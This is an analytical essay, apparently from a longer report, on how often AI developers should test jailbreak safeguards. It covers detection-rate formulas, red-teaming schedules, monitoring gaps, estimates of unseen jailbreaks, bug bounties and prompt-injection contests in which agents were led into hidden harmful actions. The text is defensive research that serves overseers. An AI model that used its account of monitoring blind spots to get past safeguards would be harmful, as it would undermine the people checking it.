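The table leaves out repair time. It would matter if the made-up developer took a month to repair each break and left the system open meanwhile. At one break a year, the share of time with broken safeguards would rise from 21% to 26% with half-yearly tests, and from 4% to 11% with monthly tests. Weekly tests would lower it only to 8.5%, and instant detection to 7.7%. Once the interval is shorter than the repair time, she gains more by speeding up repairs than by testing more often.

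Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a term for defects that were present from the start and that the tests don't probe. If the chance of such a defect is Q₀, the average unavailability is approximately

Q₀ + (1 − Q₀) × λτ/2.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safeguards have a type of hole the red team never looks for, such as one that appears only in a language none of the testers speak. With one break a year, the safeguards are broken without anyone noticing 29% of the time with half-yearly tests and 11% with weekly ones. Testing more often cannot bring this below 10%, but a more varied red team might.

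The same notes look for the interval that minimises unavailability. Testing a piece of equipment can take it out of service, so testing too often is also harmful. Safeguards can keep running during a test, but each round costs money. If a round costs c and a break adds damage at a yearly rate h, the yearly cost of testing and breaks together is about c/τ + bhτ/2. It is lowest when

τ = √(2c/(bh)).

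In the made-up example, losing the safeguards raises expected damage from $34 million to $80 million a year, so h is $46 million. If a round costs $500,000 and there is one break a year, the best interval is about 54 days. If a round cost four times as much, the best interval would only double. This calculation is cautious because it counts the full damage from the day of the break, although attackers would need time to exploit the break.

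The comparison with valves has limits because hardware wears out, whereas safeguards break because people look for ways around them. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that the usual measure, from the safety standard IEC 61508, is meant mainly for hardware, with its proof tests and repair times.

A published jailbreak may also attract attackers, whereas a failed safety valve doesn't make emergencies more common. If safeguards are broken 21% of the time and attacks are ten times as frequent during those periods, 73% of attacks will occur while safeguards are broken. The share of time that safeguards are broken is therefore a poor measure of the share of attacks that get through.

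### Rounds that miss a break

A round may also fail to find a break that is there. Let d be the chance that a round detects an existing break, with each round independent of the others. A break happens on average half an interval before the next round. The expected number of rounds that miss it is 1/d − 1, and each miss adds a full interval. The mean time before the developer notices is therefore approximately

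τ/2 + τ(1/d − 1) = τ(1/d − 1/2).

If evaluations run every six months and always detect a break, a break goes unnoticed for three months on average. The average rises to nine months if each evaluation has a 50% chance of detecting the break, and to 21 months if the chance is 25%. With an average of one break a year, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 50% raises the share of time with an unnoticed break from 21% to about 44%.

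The two-month interval also no longer guarantees that the developer will meet the three-month deadline. If each round has a 50% chance of detecting a break, the first round after a break will miss it half the time, and in those cases she will miss the deadline. To be at least 95% sure of detecting a break within two months, she would need five rounds in that time, or one every 12 days.

The value of d depends on who knows about the jailbreak. Testers who search the internet will probably find a method posted on a popular forum. A method kept within a private group is much harder to find, because the testers have to discover it themselves. The assumption that rounds are independent is also optimistic, because a team that missed a jailbreak in January because none of its members knew the technique may well miss it again in July.

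Testing more often can lower d if it leaves less time for each round. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar trade-off in its capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards hold. Its original policy called for these evaluations every three months. Anthropic says that finishing one set three days late allowed its staff to do better work. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality evaluations.

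The formula gives a rough idea of when it would make sense to evaluate safeguards less often but detect more breaks in each round. If each quarterly round detects half of the existing breaks, a break goes unnoticed for 4.5 months on average. Half-yearly rounds shorten that average only if each detects more than 80%. At 90%, the average is about 3.7 months. But a longer interval lengthens the worst case even when it improves the average, and in the simulation the worst case determines whether the risk passes the limit.

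### The schedules companies and governments have set

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and discusses how effective their safeguards are. The information may be up to 30 days old at publication, so it could be seven months old by the time the next report appears.

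Some events require an analysis sooner. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the AI itself. Discovering a new jailbreak of an existing model is not one of these events.

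Even the shortest of these intervals, three months, is longer than the two months implied by the simulation. The comparison is imperfect because a Risk Report is a published assessment that doesn't have to include a new attack on the safeguards. Anthropic separately commits to assessing jailbreaks continually through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, so it doesn't depend on the reports to discover a break, though outsiders mostly do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures.

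OpenAI has tied its main safeguard checks to stages of development and release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes internal safeguard reports that inform release decisions, and says OpenAI will publish findings with each new frontier model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began revising the framework in August. A later OpenAI post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), still calls for evaluating models and safeguards at each stage and completing a safety review before the next.

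A release check can stop a developer from releasing a model with weak safeguards, and frequent releases may lead to frequent tests. But it sets no maximum interval between tests. If a model stays in use for a year, the framework's release check might happen only once, and testing its successor gives little evidence of whether the older model's safeguards still work.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law. In it, the company writes only that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, including after deployment. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most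 capable models need updating. It must revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

A company could meet this six-month commitment by reading its old report and deciding that it still holds. In the formula, d for such a review might be close to zero for any jailbreak the company hadn't already heard of. If the review includes a fresh attack by a skilled team, d could be much higher. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote a model framework for companies that has separate sections on monitoring after release and on updating reports. This separation is sensible because a company may need to monitor much more often than it rewrites a report.

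Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028. If a yearly audit were the only test, and it always detected a break, safeguards with one break a year would be broken and unnoticed 37% of the time. At least under the simulation's assumptions, none of these schedules is short enough to be a company's main way of discovering broken safeguards. An audit could still be useful for checking whether a company runs the more frequent tests it claims to.

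### Harms that take only days

All these calculations assume that attackers need a long time to do harm after the safeguards break. Clymer and colleagues assume in their model that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. They acknowledge that a one-month response is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

In the interval condition, M is then a few days and g is a month, so the longest interval is negative and no schedule satisfies it. A faster response helps only a little. If the harm takes three days and the developer can close access in one, she would need a complete round of testing every two days, with nothing missed in any round, which a human red team that works for several weeks can't do.

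Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak, uses it immediately and finishes the attack in three days. With half-yearly evaluations, the chance that one falls within those three days is less than 2%. With weekly evaluations the chance is 43%, but if closing access takes a day, the developer can stop the attack only 29% of the time. Some cyberattacks may be this fast, especially if the AI system does most of the work itself.

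Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They also warn that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, since the attacker may finish before anyone notices a pattern. For these harms, the developer has to rely on protections already in place when the safeguards break, such as limiting the most dangerous abilities to users whose identity and purpose she has checked.

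Society can also prepare, for example by using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software before attackers exploit them. In the uplift model, these measures reduce D, the damage from a successful attack, or the chance that an attack succeeds. Halving D halves the expected damage whether the developer tests every week or once a year.

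## Continuous testing and monitoring of use

A developer who can't run a full evaluation round every few weeks can still look for broken safeguards between rounds. Continuous testing means attacking the live system every week. Monitoring means watching what users do with the system and what information about it people publish or sell. Both can reveal a break early, but they miss different things.

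| | Continuous testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Attacks the developer chooses | Requests and responses, account records, forum posts, black-market listings |
| What comes out | Successes per hour or per attempt | Suspicious cases and working jailbreaks |
| What it can't show | Attacks the testers don't think of, and how many real attackers there are | Attacks nobody recognises, and how many of them there were |

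Continuous testing differs from monitoring mainly in that the developer knows how many attacks there were. If her own team makes 1,000 attempts and none works, she can calculate an upper bound on the success rate. If monitoring finds nothing, there may have been no attacks, or several successful ones that nobody noticed.

### A red team that keeps working after release

Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the red team working after release, with months to search for jailbreaks. If somebody posts a jailbreak online, a tester who finds the post can copy it and record a success within minutes. The estimate of attacker effort falls that day instead of at the next periodic evaluation.

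In long testing, unlike in a short round, testers eventually get requests they have already fulfilled, so they know what a correct answer looks like. Heavy penalties for wrong submissions would then no longer make the test realistic, so the developer may have to use the more cautious version, in which every tester knows the answers from the start.

A standing team may also be too small to notice anything but a large drop in attacker effort in any one week. If the made-up developer spread her 400 hours of testing over six months, she would have about 15 hours a week. At a mean effort of 118 hours per success, her team would have a 12% chance of a success in any week. If the mean fell by half, the chance would rise only to 22%, and she would need many weeks to notice the difference. If the mean fell tenfold, the chance would be 72%.

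Automation could let developers test safeguards much more often. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had compared an automated red-teaming system with its own bug bounties, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties. With a system like that, a developer could repeat a test every few days instead of the few times a year that human testers could manage.

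Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not yet published the details. It compared results question by question, which doesn't show that any one automated attack worked on all eight questions, as a universal jailbreak would. Repeated runs may all miss the same weaknesses, in which case a hundred runs would be little more informative than ten.

### Rerunning known attacks

The easiest way to test continuously is to rerun known attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company regularly sends identical batches of test prompts to its own platform and to its models on Amazon's and Google's clouds, to check that the classifiers block the same content everywhere. This would quickly reveal an update that had switched off a classifier on one platform, even if no red team had attacked that platform.

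Rerunning an evaluation tests only the places on the developer's list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic had not considered these platforms a risk in its February report. It says the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that other such gaps are now more likely, and raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

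The list of attacks also gets out of date. The think tank CNAS (2026) dates Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a new technique from the UK AI Security Institute, to February 2026. Rerunning January's attacks that month would not have revealed it.

A developer therefore has to keep adding new attack methods, and old failures can help her find them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system, built by government testers, that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one. When she adds attacks, though, a rise in successes may come from the new attacks rather than from weaker safeguards. She can tell the two apart by keeping a fixed set of attacks and reporting its results separately.

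### Testing the repairs

Developers also need to test how well they repair broken safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer makes repairs daily and that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. Under these assumptions, a real attacker who finds a universal jailbreak may get only three useful answers before it stops working. A tester who finds the same jailbreak could use it on every request on the list in one afternoon.

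To correct for this, Clymer and colleagues run the repair process every 24 hours or after a tester fulfils three requests, whichever comes first. Suppose a tester needs 12 hours to find each new jailbreak and the list has 60 requests. Without repairs, she needs only one jailbreak, which takes 12 hours. If every repair works, she needs 20 jailbreaks, which take 240 hours. If a quarter of repairs fail, each jailbreak works for four requests on average, so she needs about 15 jailbreaks, which take about 180 hours.

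If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer has few repairs to learn from. Clymer and colleagues suggest making edited variations of each jailbreak, giving each variation to a different tester, and treating each as a separate scenario. Ten scenarios give a steadier estimate than one, but because the variations share one idea, they show how well the developer can repair its safeguards against that idea and provide much less evidence about the next one.

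Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested repairs for six attack strategies. They gave the defence one example of each strategy, had a language model write 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and retrained a classifier on the results. Across three models that are now old, this cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and 93.6% for altered versions, such as attacks in a different code. Without the generated attacks, about 12% of attacks still succeeded after the repair, compared with 1.3% with them.

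Repairs would probably work less well against real attackers than in Peng and colleagues' tests. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, whereas an attacker can study the repaired system and adapt. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards.

Repairs can also make a system less useful. Every method that Peng and colleagues tried made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the best one did so only slightly. *PatchBench* (2026) provides a test for such side effects in repairs that change a model's internal activity. It collects verified failures, in which a model gave clear and usable harmful help, and leaves out borderline answers. A developer can use these to check whether a repair removes the harmful behaviour and how it affects the model's answers to similar requests.

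### The statistical cost of looking often

A developer who checks often will sometimes see a problem that isn't there. Suppose she checks every week whether known attacks have become more successful, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. She could reduce that yearly chance to 5% by allowing each check only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but then each check would detect only large changes.

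A cumulative-sum chart adds up small changes over several weeks. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control. Suppose a weekly rerun of 1,000 attacks normally has 25 successes, with a standard deviation of 5. The developer keeps a running total S, which she updates each week with the number of successes x:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − 27.5).

The 27.5 is halfway between 25, the normal level, and 30, a rise she would want to notice. The total tends to stay near zero while nothing has changed, and she investigates when it passes 20.

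Suppose the counts in six successive weeks are 31, 29, 33, 30, 34 and 32. The total rises to 3.5, 5, 10.5, 13, 19.5 and then 24, so she investigates in the sixth week. If weekly counts follow a bell curve, this chart gives a false alarm about once every six and a half years and takes about eight weeks to detect a rise to 30. A rule based on each week's count alone would need a limit of about 39 successes to give false alarms as rarely, and would take about 25 weeks to detect the same rise. Both methods would detect a sudden break in the first week, because 200 successes would exceed either limit.

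Checking the results often can also make safeguards seem stronger than they are. Suppose the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the mean effort per success is at least 100 hours. Testing for 300 hours without a success would be enough by the rule of three, as would about 470 hours with one success. If a success occurs in the first 300 hours, she may keep testing until a later check gives the result she wants. If the true mean is just under 100 hours, her chance of wrongly passing is 5% at the first check and 11% by the fourth.

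A confidence sequence is a series of confidence limits that are valid at every look, so the developer can stop whenever she likes. One way to construct it is to compare how well a particular success rate r predicts the results with how well a spread of other rates does. If the other rates follow an exponential distribution with mean r, the ratio after n successes in T hours is

n! × e^(rT) / (1 + rT)^(n+1).

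If r is the true rate, the expected value of this ratio is always 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer therefore rules out r only when the ratio reaches 20. The table shows how much testing she needs to support the claim that the mean effort is at least 100 hours.

| Successes so far | Hours needed with one planned look | Hours needed with any number of looks |
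|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 | 470 | 720 |
| 2 | 630 | 930 |
| 3 | 780 | 1,120 |

Being able to check the results at any time requires roughly 50% more testing. A confidence sequence is useful for a claim about the whole period, but a cumulative-sum chart is better for detecting changes, because a confidence sequence can be slow to show one bad week after a year of good results.

### What monitoring can miss

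Monitoring covers far more activity than any red team can generate, and it shows what real attackers do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. Cases like these can correct a red team's guesses about who attacks the system and how, but they don't show what share of all misuse the company caught.

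A developer can screen requests as they arrive or analyse stored conversations later. Later analysis can be more thorough, because no user is waiting for an answer, and it can connect requests that look harmless individually. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, gives this as the official reason for the company's 30-day data retention. If an attacker's project takes six months, a developer who deletes records after 30 days will never see more than a small part of it at once.

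Anthropic planned offline monitoring in 2025 but had lowered its priority by February 2026 because the results were not "actionable enough". Anthropic again lists offline monitoring as one of the layers in its account of Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

The number of attempts that safeguards block is a poor guide to the number they miss. Suppose classifiers block 1,000 harmful requests in a month. If they catch 90% of such requests, they miss about 111, and if they catch half, they miss 1,000. The number blocked can also fall because the safeguards have become less effective. If attackers discover a jailbreak and use it for 400 requests that would otherwise have been blocked, the count falls from 1,000 to 600.

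The developer could measure the catch rate directly by having her red team use working jailbreaks from ordinary accounts and counting how many jailbreaks the monitoring detects. This would probably overestimate the catch rate, because monitoring is likely to be best at detecting methods her own staff already know.

### Estimating the jailbreaks nobody noticed

With two separate sources, the developer can estimate how many jailbreaks both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of a second catch carry the mark.

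Suppose monitoring finds 40 jailbreaks and outsiders report 25, with 10 in both groups. Monitoring found 10 of the 25 that outsiders reported, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all jailbreaks, then about 40/0.4 = 100 exist. The developer knows of 40 + 25 − 10 = 55, so about 45 are unseen. The estimate is rough because only 10 jailbreaks are in both groups, and the approximate 95% range for the total is 60 to 130.

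The calculation assumes that monitoring is equally likely to find a jailbreak whether or not outsiders report it. In practice, monitoring and outsiders probably tend to find the same easy cases, such as crude methods that many people try. When they do, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

For example, suppose 150 jailbreaks exist, 50 of them easy to find and 100 hard. Monitoring finds 30 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, while outsiders find 15 and 10. If the two sources are otherwise independent, they will have about nine easy jailbreaks and one hard one in common. The developer gets the same figures of 40 from monitoring, 25 from outsiders and 10 from both, and concludes that 45 jailbreaks are unseen when there are really 95.

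She would make this error worse if she searched her records for each reported method and counted any match as found by monitoring. She should count only what monitoring had flagged before the report arrived. The estimate can instead be too high if the sources cover different parts of the system, for instance if monitoring covers business customers while outsiders test only the public chat service. If both cover the same service, shared easy cases seem the more likely problem, so it is safer to assume that there are more than 45 unseen jailbreaks.

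The method also requires the set of jailbreaks to stay the same while both sources search. The developer therefore has to compare what each source found in the same short period, before fixes remove some jailbreaks and attackers invent others.

### Detection and repair times in developers' reports

In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or 36 to 73 days a year. If people published one such jailbreak a month, Anthropic would have to find and block each within three to six days on average to stay within that limit.

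As of February 2026, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since it launched its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Since then, it has paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. The firms found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but Anthropic admits that they may have failed to get into the right ones.

Anthropic learned of jailbreaks through its bug bounty and outside testers, and these took longer to fix than it had hoped. It had fixed all but the most recent, but it didn't publish the repair times, so outsiders can't calculate how long the safeguards were vulnerable. Many of the jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, and Anthropic reasons that fixing them may also block methods it hasn't found. This is plausible, but similarity among known jailbreaks is weak evidence that undiscovered ones exploit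 the same weaknesses.

One publicly known repair time is the two weeks Anthropic took to train a new classifier for Claude Fable 5. Such figures can be misleading if outsiders can't verify the repair, as with OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5.

Repair times for ordinary software vary widely. In a sample of vulnerabilities that *Talos* (2017) examined, programmers fixed 43.4% within a week of disclosure and another 23.3% within a month, but the remaining third took longer. One vulnerability took five attempts to fix, the last 96 days after the first. A developer with a similar record who had promised to repair every jailbreak within a month would break that promise a third of the time. She would then have to restrict access until she finished the repair.

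Developers may be able to notice a break sooner. Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. Faster investigation would help with attacks that leave suspicious traces, but not with those that look like ordinary use.

### The case for periodic rounds

Continuous methods are better than rounds for noticing that something has changed, but worse for measuring how strong the safeguards are. If the model, the classifiers, the testers and the questions all change from week to week, the developer can't tell which of them caused a rise in successful attacks. In a round, she can keep most of them fixed.

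In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same 264 harmful prompts, both unaltered and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and graded all the responses by the same standard. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the unaltered prompts to 18.65% for the rewritten ones. Keeping the underlying requests and grading the same makes it much easier to attribute this difference to the attacks. Later versions of the benchmark can use the same design to compare models tested at different times.

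Maple and colleagues also keep the attack prompts secret, partly so that developers can't train their models on them. A developer who reruns the same prompts on a live system every week has to keep them out of her training data too, or her results will improve even if the safeguards don't.

The benchmark can give inaccurate results even under fixed conditions. Its automated graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, perhaps because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The benchmark also covers only known techniques that fit in a single message, so it can't measure how much effort an attacker would need to invent a new one.

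Human experts are more likely to invent new attacks, and a round of testing lets them concentrate on one task. A tester who spends 40 hours on a system in one week will probably get further than one who spends 90 minutes a week on it for six months, because the part-time tester has to keep relearning a system that may have changed since her last session. Anthropic runs a continuous bug bounty and generally also runs a dedicated one before deploying a significant change to its classifiers.

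A developer can use periodic rounds to estimate attacker effort and continuous testing and monitoring to learn when the estimate no longer applies. With one break a year and half-yearly rounds, an unnoticed break would be present 21% of the time. If continuous methods detected half of all breaks within a week, that share would fall to about 12%. Almost all of the 12% would come from breaks that only the next round reveals, so checking daily instead of weekly would barely reduce it. Testers or sources that find different kinds of jailbreaks would help more.

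## Bug bounties as a source of evidence on attacker effort

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a system. Netscape ran an early one for software in 1995, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), and AI companies now use them to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a bounty could provide the continuous evaluation they prefer. A bounty can also attract testers whose skills the developer's own team lacks. But an unclaimed reward is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or few people may have tried to break them.

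### The terms of a jailbreak bounty

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the terms of one current programme. Researchers can apply at any time, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement and take part through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. They receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a test copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which it grades at its sole discretion using an internal rubric.

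Anthropic sends ordinary security flaws, such as a badly configured server, to a separate channel. OpenAI has three kinds of programme. Its Security Bug Bounty covers flaws such as those that let users see data without permission. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March, covers abuse specific to AI, such as prompt injection. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns on particular harms.

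A large payment for a flaw in a login page does not show how long a jailbreak takes, so a developer should record rewards for security flaws separately from rewards for jailbreaks. However, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty also accepts reports of ways to evade bans and other account restrictions, and a developer could use these reports to check the time that a ban evaluation adds to an evasion cost curve.

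### Campaigns and standing programmes

A bounty with a closing date is itself an evaluation round in which the developer pays outside testers only for results. OpenAI and Anthropic both started with bounties of this kind and later added standing programmes.

| Bounty | Target | Top reward | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Safeguards before release | $15,000 | Campaign |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | New classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Until 18 May |
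| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, ten questions | $25,000 | Campaign |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5, ten questions | $25,000 | Campaign |
| Anthropic, terms of March 2026 | Latest model, set of biology questions | $35,000 | Standing |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Until 27 July |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 | Standing |

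Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) report the first two rewards. OpenAI's first two campaigns, which it announced in *Bio bug bounty* and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty*, offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten biology and chemistry questions answered with a single prompt.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that reward but cut the number of questions to five. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application, and accepted applications from 23 April to 22 June. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the campaign would become a standing private programme and doubled the reward. Applicants still give their affiliation and experience, and successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

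Sharma et al. and Cunningham et al. published detailed results from Anthropic's bounties. OpenAI's July announcement gives no results for GPT-5.5, not even the number of participants or whether anyone had won. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed it, or to attract more applicants. Outsiders can't tell which, so the announcement provides no evidence about how much effort jailbreaking GPT-5.5 takes.

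A standing programme provides continuous evidence only about the systems it covers. After 27 July, OpenAI's programme covered only GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's test access follows its latest model. Neither programme therefore provides new evidence about the safeguards of older models that are still in use.

### Gray Swan's contests

Fuller figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that pays members of the public to attack AI models on its Arena website. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. Participants hid instructions in emails, code or web pages that an AI agent would read. To win, they had to make the agent take a harmful action, usually without revealing it to the user. These attacks are prompt injections, so the success rates don't apply to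 jailbreaks, but the contest is a good example of how to keep records.

Gray Swan counted every attempt, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Excluding duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The overall rate was one success in 31 attempts, ranging from about one in 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to one in 200 for Claude Opus 4.5. Counting only submissions would have raised the overall rate to about one in eight and made the models look four times as easy to attack.

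The organisers also hid the models' names and varied which model each participant saw first. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. This makes the comparison between models fairer than one between two companies' bounties, which may attract very different people, although the number of attempts still varied between models.

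For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. This seems to support the rule of three's assumption of a constant success rate for participants as a group, though an individual's chance of success may still have changed as she learned. The successes were not independent. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Treating the 63 attacks as separate discoveries would greatly understate the effort needed to discover such a method.

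Gray Swan opened a larger contest on 20 October, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios due each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacks on agents take more technical skill. A later contest could therefore produce fewer successes even if the safeguards are no stronger.

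Prizes in such contests also go to a small share of participants. In a 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan awarded cash to 161 people out of thousands. The payments therefore show little about what the work would have cost, as with Anthropic's first bounty.

### Principles for reporting safeguard bypasses

In their joint post *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute consider how well the usual ways of reporting software flaws would suit AI safeguards. They discuss bounty and disclosure programmes for what they call safeguard bypasses. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two organisations drew partly on the institute's experience judging a Gray Swan contest.

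Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the principles. Developers should have good basic security practices before starting a programme. They should also review their systems and deal with the weaknesses they find, so that participants don't spend time reporting problems the developers could have found themselves. The scope should define success clearly, and reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through a unique identifier for each one.

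Reports need to be reproduced because a model may answer differently the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty therefore requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. A jailbreak bounty needs a similar rule, because a method that worked once by luck is weaker evidence of what an attacker could rely on than a method that works repeatedly.

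The two agencies warn that triage, the sorting and managing of reports, can take a lot of work. If a developer receives 200 reports a month and each takes two hours to reproduce and grade, triage takes 400 hours of skilled work a month, more than the 353 hours of testing in the made-up round. Nicholas McKenzie of Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties, says in TechNadu's *Bug Bounty Programs* that low-quality reports written by AI are becoming a major burden. A backlog also gives attackers more time, because a valid report can't lead to a repair until somebody reads it.

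The agencies also caution that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave open how to judge the severity of a bypass, what incentives to offer, and how public a programme should be. The last choice involves a trade-off for anyone estimating effort, because a private programme makes it easier to know who took part and for how long, while a public one reaches a more varied group but may leave the developer unsure how many people tried.

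In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that capable researchers may be avoiding the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties because of the non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without permission, even after they have been fixed. The evidence that researchers are opting out is thin, mainly critical comments on an internet forum, but the concern is reasonable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited period of secrecy instead, which would still give the developer time to fix a jailbreak before it is disclosed to attackers.

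Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offer even less evidence because they exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Anthropic has also opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which anyone may use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. This should help Anthropic hear of problems, but a lack of reports would be very weak evidence of security because nobody knows how many people are looking for jailbreaks.

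### When nobody claims the reward

Suppose the made-up developer opens a private bounty after her January round and offers $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. She accepts 60 people, and by July nobody has claimed the reward. If they worked 3,000 hours in total, the rule of three supports a mean effort of at least 1,000 hours per success. If only 12 of them did any work, for 15 hours each, the total is 180 hours and the lower bound is 60 hours. An outsider who knows only that 60 researchers were accepted and nobody won can't distinguish these cases.

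The bound is lower if some finders keep or sell their jailbreaks instead of reporting them. If a share s of successes reaches the developer and participants work T hours without a report, the lower bound becomes

s × T/3.

With 3,000 hours and half of the successes reported, the bound falls from 1,000 hours to 500.

A developer who provides a separate test copy of her model, as Anthropic does, can search its logs for successes that participants didn't report. Anthropic also lists testing its monitoring in this way as one of its programme's purposes. But the logs won't include participants' work on another company's model or on ordinary accounts that she can't link to them. She can ask participants about such work, but those who intend to keep a jailbreak for themselves are unlikely to tell her.

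The rules of a bounty may also be stricter than an attacker's needs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign required one prompt that got the model to answer all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it works on all five only 33% of the time, and would have worked on all ten questions in an earlier campaign 11% of the time. An attacker could reword the prompt for the questions that failed. The campaign for ChatGPT agent allowed for this with a second prize of $10,000 for a team that got all ten questions answered using several prompts.

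The rules can also favour the participants. Free access and a ready-made list of questions save them work that a real attacker would have to do, so an unclaimed reward is more reassuring. The developer has to consider each difference separately, because some make a bounty easier than a real attack and others make it harder.

### The reward as a price

Measuring security by price predates jailbreak bounties. Schechter (2002) argued in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* that the cost of breaking into a system is an effective measure of its security. Developers could measure this cost from the start of testing until they retire the product, and use it to show customers that one product is more secure than another. He reasoned that without such a measure, companies gain little competitive advantage from securing their products.

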